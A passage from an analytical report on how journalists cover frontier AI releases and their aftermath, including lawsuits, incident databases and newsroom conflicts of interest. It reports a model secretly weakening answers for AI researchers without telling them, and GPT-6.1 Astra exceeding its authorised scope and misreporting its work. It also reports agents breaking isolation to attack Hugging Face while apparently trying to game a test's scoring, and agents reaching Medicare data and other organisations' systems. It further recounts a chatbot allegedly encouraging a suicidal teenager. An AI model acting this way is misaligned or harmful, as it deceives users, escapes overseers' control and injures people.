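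Two independent specialists found the restriction reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison supported it on the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The security expert Bruce Schneier thought it was in many respects the responsible disclosure that researchers had long urged, but he objected to how little the public had been told (Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*). The comparison with responsible disclosure fits this case better than it did GPT-2, because software companies can fix a flaw in a browser during the delay.

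### Were the warnings marketing?

Other commentators suspected that Anthropic's warning was advertising. Alex Stamos, who works at the security start-up Corridor, mocked the company's "marketing schtick" of publishing cute cartoons about products too dangerous to use. David Sacks, who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, accused it of "a history of scare tactics". *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, quotes both men, who also said that the threat was real. The warning could be accurate even if Anthropic profited from it.

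Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?* raised the related suspicion that criticism of Mythos might be "criti-hype", meaning that it accepts the company's claims about its product's power and so helps to spread them.

Newport raised a more useful objection in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointing out that researchers had worried about AI hacking for years. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of the known flaws researchers gave it. Mythos Preview could also find unknown flaws, but so could Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, which had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios.

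The disagreement was therefore partly about how big an advance Mythos Preview was. Schneier reports that in Anthropic's test, Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship managed two. Outsiders without access to the model couldn't repeat that test, but they could give older models the code containing the since-repaired flaws and see whether those models found them too.

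The evidence about Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos Preview is mixed. Mint calculated that participants pay five times as much for it as for Opus once their free credits run out, so the restricted release had commercial value. But Anthropic also gave up whatever it could have earned from selling the model to everyone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that one Anthropic investor found Amodei's warnings credible, while others wanted him to tone them down. Their objection suggests that investors did not generally see the warnings as good publicity.

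OpenAI's reaction shows why a rival's criticism should be treated with care. Altman had criticised Anthropic for restricting access. On 30 April OpenAI announced that it would offer its own security model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to approved "critical cyber defenders", according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026). That decision suggests that restriction was a sensible precaution, and it should count for more than Altman's remarks, although companies also copy one another's marketing.

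The experts who made predictions also had commercial interests. Wendy Whitmore of the security firm Palo Alto Networks told AFP that she expected "some sort of catastrophic attack" connected with AI agents within the year. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike feared a flood of newly discovered flaws. Both companies sell protection against such attacks and were partners in Anthropic's programme. AFP named CrowdStrike as a partner but left Palo Alto Networks off its partial list, so readers couldn't have learned of that firm's connection from the story.

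AFP also mentioned reports that the heads of America's biggest banks had met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell about the model. A meeting like that shows officials were worried, but not whether they had evidence beyond Anthropic's.

The count of flaws has since grown, but it still comes from the company. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says security teams using Claude have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws.

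### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

On 9 June, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It said new guardrails would stop people from misusing the model's hacking skills. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. The filing gave Anthropic an obvious reason to want a new product, but it wasn't evidence of whether the guardrails worked.

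Within hours the argument had moved to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it would deliberately give a weaker answer without telling the user. But for requests about hacking or biology, the user saw a notice and got a less powerful model. Anthropic had written in the card that the AI-development limit was "not visible to the user", so critics could prove it existed without testing the model.

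It was hard for outsiders to establish how many people the hidden limits affected. Anthropic estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic, but only Anthropic had the records. Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to the effect on AI researchers, who are a tiny share of all users. Futurism reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis said filters were already interfering with its work. That may well have been true, but a user who gets a bad answer from a model with hidden limits can't tell whether the limits caused it.

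Critics disputed Anthropic's stated motive for the safeguard, which was to avoid accelerating "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that such "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies had exaggerated safety risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hampering elsewhere.

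A hidden limit is harder to evade because users who don't know about it won't try rephrasing their questions. It also hurts competitors. The system card was consistent with either purpose, and Anthropic may have had both.

Goldman's choice of sources helped readers judge how widespread the anger was. The critics included open-source researchers, safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and a former employee, Behnam Neyshabur. She also quoted praise for the model from Andrej Karpathy and disclosed that he had joined Anthropic the month before.

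On 10 June Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, warning that the filters might block harmless requests more often while the company refined them. Headlines called this a walk-back, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the restriction remained. Anthropic would now tell users when Fable 5 refused a request or sent them to a weaker model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals.

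The critics' case against the hidden safeguard was about honesty towards customers, and the system card was all the evidence they needed. Nobody had shown that the safeguard had damaged anyone's work.

### The government's request over GPT-5.6

Days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic disputed the order but briefly took both models offline. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traced the six months from a long essay of warnings to this shutdown and concluded that the company was in an impossible position.

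The government became involved earlier in OpenAI's next release. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the company would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. The Information broke the story, citing two people familiar with the matter and a memo that Altman sent the next day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identified the two White House offices that had made the request, citing one unnamed source. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

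OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June, so the anonymous sources were right about the main fact. They were less useful on how much power the government had. Altman told staff in his memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI publicly wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Fortune that it supplied names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

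These accounts could describe the same arrangement, but "approving", unlike "feedback", implies that the government could refuse a customer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations received access. To settle the question, a reporter would need to know whether the government had rejected any others.

Commentators also disputed whether the process was voluntary. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking agencies to create a voluntary system for examining models before release. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but said it didn't want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default". The Decoder wrote that the episode showed how little choice companies had. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already accused the government of creating a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics warned that without published criteria or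 a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

An unnamed source gave Axios a more favourable account of the government's motive, saying that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration hadn't suddenly become stricter. If the comparison was fair, that capability arrived sooner than Graham had forecast in April. He had predicted at least six months, but OpenAI released the model to the public three months later, on 9 July.

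The comparison is doubtful, though. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce a working one. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on Firefox. The companies may have used quite different tests, so these results don't show which model was better at hacking.

Altman had told staff that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and that timing proved accurate. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved the release after talks that Altman called a "collaborative back and forth".

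### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

By August, OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly disagreeing about whether they needed to pause. Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A few days later, OpenAI stopped some work on its models over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* presented this as a contest between companies, and its headline implied that OpenAI had lost. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

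On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reported Jain's explanation that there is a trade-off, because a model too cautious about its limits may give up when a task becomes difficult, and that GPT-6.1 had been better than earlier models at persisting.

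Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI hadn't released the model, but not how badly it had done, because Jain gave no scores and the public didn't know what standard it had to meet. The next day the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* offered journalists comments from academics. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined "scope and authorisation", so he had to give his own interpretation of the phrase. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the available information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

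Neither of them had tested GPT-6.1. Their approval shows that withholding a model that fails its safety tests is a sensible rule, but it isn't independent evidence that the model was unsafe.

Jackson (2026) predicted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some people would call this decision marketing too. He conceded that alarming statements by AI executives had made their products seem more powerful. But investors had recently responded badly to talk of unsafe models, OpenAI had to cancel the release just before its annual developer event, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

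The decision may also have a simpler, commercial explanation. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, and customers might have complained even if it never did anything dangerous. If safety and self-interest both favoured the decision, we can learn little from it about what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these failings. Jackson pointed out that readers had to take OpenAI's word for that. Outsiders couldn't begin to judge the fixes until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

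### Should the developer decide alone?

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right choice but found it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's at all. The company had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argued that any developer has strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market, because competitors can take its customers if it holds back. He wanted a legal framework under which governments could assess models and decide whether they were safe enough. Barez and Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, also called for outside oversight or government regulation.

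Sacks took the opposite view in the CBS report, saying AI companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". CBS gave little of his reasoning, but the year's other cases support a stronger argument. The developer has the test records, understands the model best and can change it within days. If Anthropic was right in February that even its own evaluations were often inconclusive, a regulator would have no settled test to apply.

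Governments also have their own interests. Fortune (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in the dispute over military use before the Commerce Department acted against the company's models. Officials who can block releases could use that power to punish a company for refusing them something else. In September, OpenAI held back a model with no public sign that a government had told it to.

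Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run the tests, but it doesn't mean they should have the final say. Drug companies test their own medicines, and a regulator still decides whether they can sell them. The danger of political favouritism is a stronger argument against informal approval, such as GPT-5.6 went through, than against published rules with a right of appeal.

OpenAI's restraint in September doesn't bind its competitors, which is the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause pledge. In the same policy, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Sacks's position looks weaker when a developer with strong commercial reasons to keep the decision for itself takes this view. His position is strongest for the period before such an arrangement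 exists, when the practical alternative to a company's judgement may be an official approving customers one at a time.

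## How does coverage change once results are known?

When a model harms someone, people outside the AI industry may hold evidence that the developer doesn't have or hasn't published. A family can read a dead relative's conversations with a chatbot, and a hacked company can examine its own systems. Lawyers and regulators can demand documents, and outside investigators can sometimes read the developer's records. Reporters covering a release plan rarely have sources like these.

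The new sources have their own interests. A family that sues wants to win, a hacked company may want to show that it responded well, and an attorney general may be thinking of the next election. The developer is still a source, and often the only one that can tell which model was involved.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August they sued OpenAI and Altman, claiming that GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, was defective and that the company had failed to warn people about it. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's part in his death would have stayed hidden if the family hadn't searched.

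The family's lawyers publicised the case themselves. Tech Justice Law Project, which was representing the family, issued a press release about the lawsuit, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). Another of the family's lawyers, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family was therefore challenging a deployment decision that OpenAI had made 15 months earlier.

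Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what a chatbot told someone because they preserve the exact words, so nobody has to rely on a grieving parent's memory. The lawyers quoted many exchanges and wrote that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. They also wrote that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

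The counts need more care than the quotations. A message urging Adam to call a crisis line could count as a mention of suicide, and so could one that encouraged suicide. The complaint presents the flags as produced by OpenAI's systems at the time, but the lawyers may have obtained them later by running the messages through the company's moderation tool. If so, the flags show only that OpenAI's software could have produced a warning, not that the company had one and failed to act on it. The tool was unreliable in any case, since it gave the last photograph Adam sent a score of zero for self-harm risk.

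OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It argued that ChatGPT hadn't caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken the terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Edelson called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

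Both sides' counts could be accurate. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still encourage the same person in other messages. The complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. To judge the recommendations, a reader would need to see what ChatGPT wrote before and after each one.

For some weeks the public could see the family's excerpts but not the full transcripts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively, and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal to protect sensitive information. In December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. OpenAI also stressed that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, a fact already in the complaint, in a message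 the lawyers quoted.

Complete transcripts could show whether ChatGPT's safeguards worked, but even they couldn't show what Adam would have done without it.

The evidence about the release decision is thinner. The lawyers relied on press reports and reused the Washington Post's anonymous sources for their claim that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for only a week, so their account doesn't independently confirm the Post's. They also alleged that Altman had moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and had personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's emails or sworn testimony could confirm or refute these allegations.

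It is also unclear how that week of testing relates to Adam's death. The tests were for catastrophic risks, not for conversations with a distressed teenager, so a longer period might have made no difference to him. The lawyers responded that the rushed schedule had led OpenAI to write contradictory rules for the model. The model had to refuse requests about self-harm, but it also had to assume that users meant well and couldn't ask them to clarify their intentions. Outsiders can look for the contradiction in the rules OpenAI published, but they would need internal records to show that haste caused it.

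The lawyers also quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission was about an update that OpenAI shipped about two weeks after Adam died and withdrew in late April 2025. Earlier versions may well have had the same fault, but the admission doesn't establish that they did.

### Many lawsuits, fewer independent sources

More families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025, filing seven lawsuits in California. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped 12 ChatGPT cases, including the Raines', so that one court could handle them. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused the cases until the courts assigned a trial judge.

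The twelve cases are not quite independent pieces of evidence. The lawyers who asked for the grouping argued that the cases involved the same product and even the same version. If unconnected users had similar experiences with one version, that would be a reason to suspect the product. But law firms choose their clients, and a firm with a theory about a chatbot will look for people whose experiences fit it.

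Officials' lawsuits can overlap even more. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had filed separately but shared counsel, and that large passages of their complaints were identical. A headline saying that eight states sued is accurate, but it doesn't show that eight teams investigated and reached the same conclusion.

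A complaint contains one side's claims, and a court may take years to test them. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit by James Gates, who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates may still be right, and civil courts require less proof than criminal ones. But a reader who saw only the news of his lawsuit wouldn't know that the events behind it were in doubt.

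Bereaved relatives often supply the most detailed part of a story. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, opens with Charbel Habib of Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15. He told the reporter that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The count can be checked against the logs, but it can't show how the words affected Mathias. Habib's interpretation still deserves a hearing because he knew his son.

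The court process is slow. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026, almost a year after the Raines sued, a judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the grouped cases. There is no known verdict on whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. If OpenAI's internal records on the launch of GPT-4o ever become public, it may be long after most people have stopped using the model.

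### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face was the first to disclose it, on 16 July, before anyone had publicly said who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out the attack.

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether the public would hear about it. OpenAI might have found and disclosed the attack without that announcement, but nobody can know when. A target with poorer monitoring might not have noticed the attack.

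Hugging Face established that someone had broken in. OpenAI identified who was responsible, and its account is easy to believe because it was so damaging to the company. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports from METR and from Redwood, an AI safety research group. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

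METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to work out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. That conclusion is less certain than the counts, because models can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning. METR called its investigation brief, and it almost certainly needed records from OpenAI to count the agents' messages. Its report is still much better evidence than a press statement, because METR could examine what the agents had done and publish conclusions under its own name.

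Reporters then went back to the decisions made before the attack, which is how the two OpenAI employees' emails about poor monitoring became news.

### Disclosures by the developer

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and that the company had set up the tests wrongly. The tests went back to April, according to the agency. Reuters reported on 9 September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

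The breaches almost certainly happened, because a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself. It is much harder to tell whether the account was complete, because Anthropic decided which records to search and what counted as a breach. The fourth incident shows that the July disclosure did not cover every incident. No outside investigation comparable to METR's is publicly known.

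The Australian case took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents had accessed data held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australian officials, as Jackson complained, and the public learned of the access only months after it happened. A delay can be legitimate while investigators work out what happened and the victim fixes the vulnerability. But during those months, people judging OpenAI's record had no public information about a serious incident.

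Patients in Australia had no chat logs to search, and no independent account of how much data the agents reached has emerged. The patients were in a weaker position than the Raines or Hugging Face because they depended on the developer and their government for any information.

### How a harm reaches an incident database

Incident databases are public catalogues of reported AI harms and near-harms, compiled mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database uses the word "allegedly" in its title for the Raine case, and the reports attached to the entry include OpenAI's statement objecting to selective quotation. This is good practice because anyone who looks up the case can also find OpenAI's defence.

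A harm has to pass four filters to appear in such a database:

- Detection: somebody notices the harm. Adam Raine's parents did so only because they searched his devices.
- Attribution: somebody connects it to an AI system. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before it could have known that OpenAI's agents were behind it.
- Disclosure: somebody who knows about the connection makes it public. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal had asked.
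- Capture: the people or software running the database find the report and accept it.

The filters can remove most cases. For example, if half of the remaining cases pass each of the four filters, one in 16 reaches the database. The filters can also distort comparisons. Suppose two harms are equally common, but cases of the first have a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and cases of the second have a 50 per cent chance. The database would then contain about ten cases of the first for every one of the second.

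Trends are also hard to read because the number of reported incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). If reports double in a year when use also doubles, the systems may be no more dangerous than before.

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests and three were broader accounts. The researchers estimated that the entries represented two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Much of that increase may come from one of the broader accounts, which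 drew on OpenAI's own statement about numbers of users.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately, then comparing how fast each has grown. If harm has grown faster, each use has become riskier on average. When the data are too poor to tell, they recommend leaving the question unanswered rather than treating missing reports as evidence of no harm.

Official reporting won't necessarily fill the gaps. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports. SB 53 also covers only a handful of frontier developers and only very severe events. Public databases will probably keep depending on journalists, lawsuits and voluntary disclosures.

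### What the records of harm to children leave out

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI had harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,143 of the incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 141 from AIAAIC, an independent repository, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Someone who consulted only the AI Incident Database would have had a very different view of the incidents. Many of the 1,331 did not involve frontier models, since the collection also covers self-driving taxis, TikTok recommendations and apps that make fake nude images.

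The researchers gave each incident one label for the harm to individuals. Sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) together made up a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69.

Parents can't use these figures to judge which danger is most common. A fake nude image that circulates in a school is likely to pass all four filters, because classmates see it, the use of AI is obvious, and the police or a newspaper may get involved. A child's gradual dependence on a chatbot may never lead to an event that anyone could report. Parents may not see the conversations, and the child may not regard them as harmful. Jiao and colleagues therefore expect dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term trouble regulating emotions to be undercounted. They infer this from how reporting works, since they had no way to count the missing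 cases.

Some of the loss happens after an incident enters the database. In one of the researchers' examples, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. They labelled the harm as loss of life and recorded his dependence on the chatbot only in a separate label for what had gone wrong. This is a reasonable way to classify a death, but it means a well-documented case of dependency is not counted in the total for psychological harm.

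The collection also has no accounts from the children themselves, only from others such as journalists, regulators, companies and parties to lawsuits. The sources are mostly in English, and the researchers didn't record which country each incident happened in, so the study can't show how badly it covers the rest of the world.

Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 incidents mainly to how people or organisations had designed, deployed or governed a product, and only 196 to a technical failure of the model. If that is right, a developer's tests of a model before release would miss most of the reported ways in which children come to harm. The researchers treat this finding as provisional because their coders often disagreed about causes, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions. They also didn't record which company was responsible,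 so nobody can use the figures to compare different developers' releases.

### The two stages compared

The cases suggest the following differences between coverage of a release policy and coverage of its results.

| | Policy stage | Outcome stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Executives, officials, rival companies, experts who usually lack access | Users and families, affected organisations, lawyers, regulators, investigators |
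| Evidence | Policies, system cards, test scores, forecasts | Chat logs, system records, court filings, incident reports |
| Main question | Does the risk justify the plan? | What happened, and could the developer have prevented it? |
| Typical error | Reporting a forecast or a company's claim as a fact | Treating a vivid case as typical, or a bad result as proof of a bad decision |

Hindsight distorts coverage of the executives' decision. Once people know that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the employees' earlier warning looks impossible to ignore. A fair account has to start from what the executives knew at the time.

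The contrast has exceptions. Some policy-stage claims come with hard evidence, such as the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found and maintainers had already fixed. Outcome-stage stories can also rely on the company as heavily as launch coverage does. When Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, almost all the information came from the company, including the number of break-ins.

The two kinds of evidence often appear in the same story. Reuters exposed Meta's chatbot rules, a policy document, when the chatbots were already in use. The Raines' lawyers used chat logs from 2025 to attack a release decision from 2024. OpenAI's test results for GPT-6.1 Astra were bad enough to stop its release, so the public never used the model and could provide no evidence about it.

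A more serious exception is a release after which little goes wrong. Nobody sues, no victim comes forward, and there is nothing to investigate, so the new sources in the table don't appear. They appear only after a bad or apparently bad result. After the full release of GPT-2, reporters had no injured family to interview and little reason to revisit whether OpenAI had been right to wait. Outcome-stage coverage is therefore a poor guide to how often releases go badly, even if every story is accurate.

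### What research on public policy can add

No published study appears to have compared coverage of AI releases by stage. The table rests on a few prominent cases, which became prominent partly because they make good stories. Coding several hundred articles might show that the stages differ less than these examples suggest.

Research on government offers a partial comparison. Sciarini, Tresch and Varone (2013) compared how much attention the media and political institutions gave to different issues in each of four phases of Swiss political decision-making between 1996 and 2003. The phases were initiation, when an issue gets onto the agenda; preparation, when officials work out a proposal; the parliamentary phase; and the referendum.

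Media and political attention followed opposite patterns across the phases. Both groups concentrated on fewer issues in the initiation and referendum phases. Their priorities matched most closely in the preparatory and referendum phases, which the researchers consider the most decisive. This correlation doesn't establish whether journalists influenced politicians, politicians influenced journalists, or both reacted to the same events.

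The relationship between the press and decision-makers can change during a decision, and this is probably true for AI companies too. A study of AI coverage that combined articles from before and after a release could therefore miss the most important part of the period.

The details of the Swiss case apply less well to AI developers. Swiss journalists can follow a proposal through a public process and know when the vote will take place. A developer prepares its decision in private, and reporters often first hear of it when the company announces it. Unless an insider talks, they may not cover the period when scrutiny could have the most influence. Companies also hold no referendum, so the public never gets a formal chance to overrule them.

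The Swiss study also ends too early to test the contrast in the table. All four of its phases come before a policy takes effect, so they all belong to the policy stage. Sciarini and colleagues measured which issues received attention, not whether the coverage was accurate or who was quoted. We can't tell from their results whether journalists became better informed or more critical once people were living with a policy's consequences.

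## How reliable and independent are the critics?

Critics of frontier developers have their own interests. Reporters want early access to models and executives. Publishers sell articles to AI companies or sue them for copying. Some reporters and watchdog groups depend on donors who have firm opinions about AI. These interests can make scrutiny too soft or too harsh, and one news organisation can have several at once.

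TIME magazine signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI in June 2024. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that TIME has also hosted four reporters paid by a non-profit whose donors worry about AI risk. In February 2026, TIME broke the news that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge, a story that would have been hard to predict from any of these ties.

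### Early access and embargoes

Under an embargo, a developer briefs reporters before a launch, and they agree not to publish until a set time. This gives them a chance to read a 300-page system card before writing about it. The company gets a burst of coverage on the day it chooses. It also chooses who gets access, which was one of EFF's complaints about GPT-2.

An embargo does more damage when it prevents reporters from including independent criticism in their stories. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration briefed selected reporters a day early on its plans to regulate e-cigarettes, on condition that they contacted no outside sources before the embargo ended. If a developer set that condition for a model launch, the first day's coverage would rely mostly on its executives.

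Fear of losing access is harder to document, because it mostly affects the questions a reporter decides not to ask. Newsroom rules tend to cover more tangible favours. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* requires staff to refuse reporting trips paid for by the people they are covering, and to disclose any exception. A private preview of a model can leave a reporter feeling as obliged as a paid trip would, though it costs the company almost nothing.

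### Licensing deals and lawsuits

By May 2025, several dozen publishers had signed licensing agreements with OpenAI or revenue-sharing agreements with the AI search company Perplexity, according to the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology.

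Publishers usually answer worries about such deals by saying that their newsrooms are independent of the business side. The Journal's record partly supports this, since it broke the story that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But one scoop can't rule out a subtler effect on coverage. Comparing publishers that signed deals with similar ones that didn't, before and after the signing, would give better evidence.

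The pressure may be greatest when a contract is up for renewal. Facebook promised in 2021 to spend $1 billion on journalism over three years, but decided in 2022 not to renew licensing agreements for its news tab. In 2024, Tow Center researchers interviewed 34 people, mostly from news organisations, and heard AI licensing deals described both as "a really scary moment for journalism" and as possibly "free money".

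A publisher that is suing an AI company has the opposite interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles, claiming billions of dollars in damages, and spent $10.8 million on the litigation in 2024. As a safeguard, the paper discloses the lawsuit in its coverage, as it did in its 2026 story about the OpenAI employees who had warned of poor monitoring.

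There is little sign that the lawsuit turned the Times against the industry. The Times articles in Barakat's sample, which began within days of the filing, still relied mainly on industry sources, but this is only weak evidence.

### OpenAI's complaint about an NBC reporter

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it, and that they considered this a form of intimidation. Tani reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about the reporting.

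The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that pays journalists to work in other organisations' newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was a Tarbell donor. NBC quietly added a note disclosing this conflict of interest. The note did not correct any facts in the story.

OpenAI was right that readers should have known. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the company was "attempting to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". He also had a point, because OpenAI had acknowledged sending the subpoenas, and that was true regardless of who paid the reporter. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

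The institute gave only $150,000 of the almost $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022 listed in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database compiled from public sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 per cent. Coefficient manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is concerned about severe risks from AI, and Tani says it has ties to Anthropic. For a reader judging a Tarbell fellow's story about OpenAI, Tarbell's connection to Coefficient matters more than the one OpenAI complained about.

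### What a firewall can and can't do

Tarbell claims to have two firewalls, one between its donors and its own work and one between itself and the newsrooms it supports. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that it names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. But Fox News's Briceno (2026) reported in *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that TIME and The Verge were not disclosing the arrangement in August 2026.

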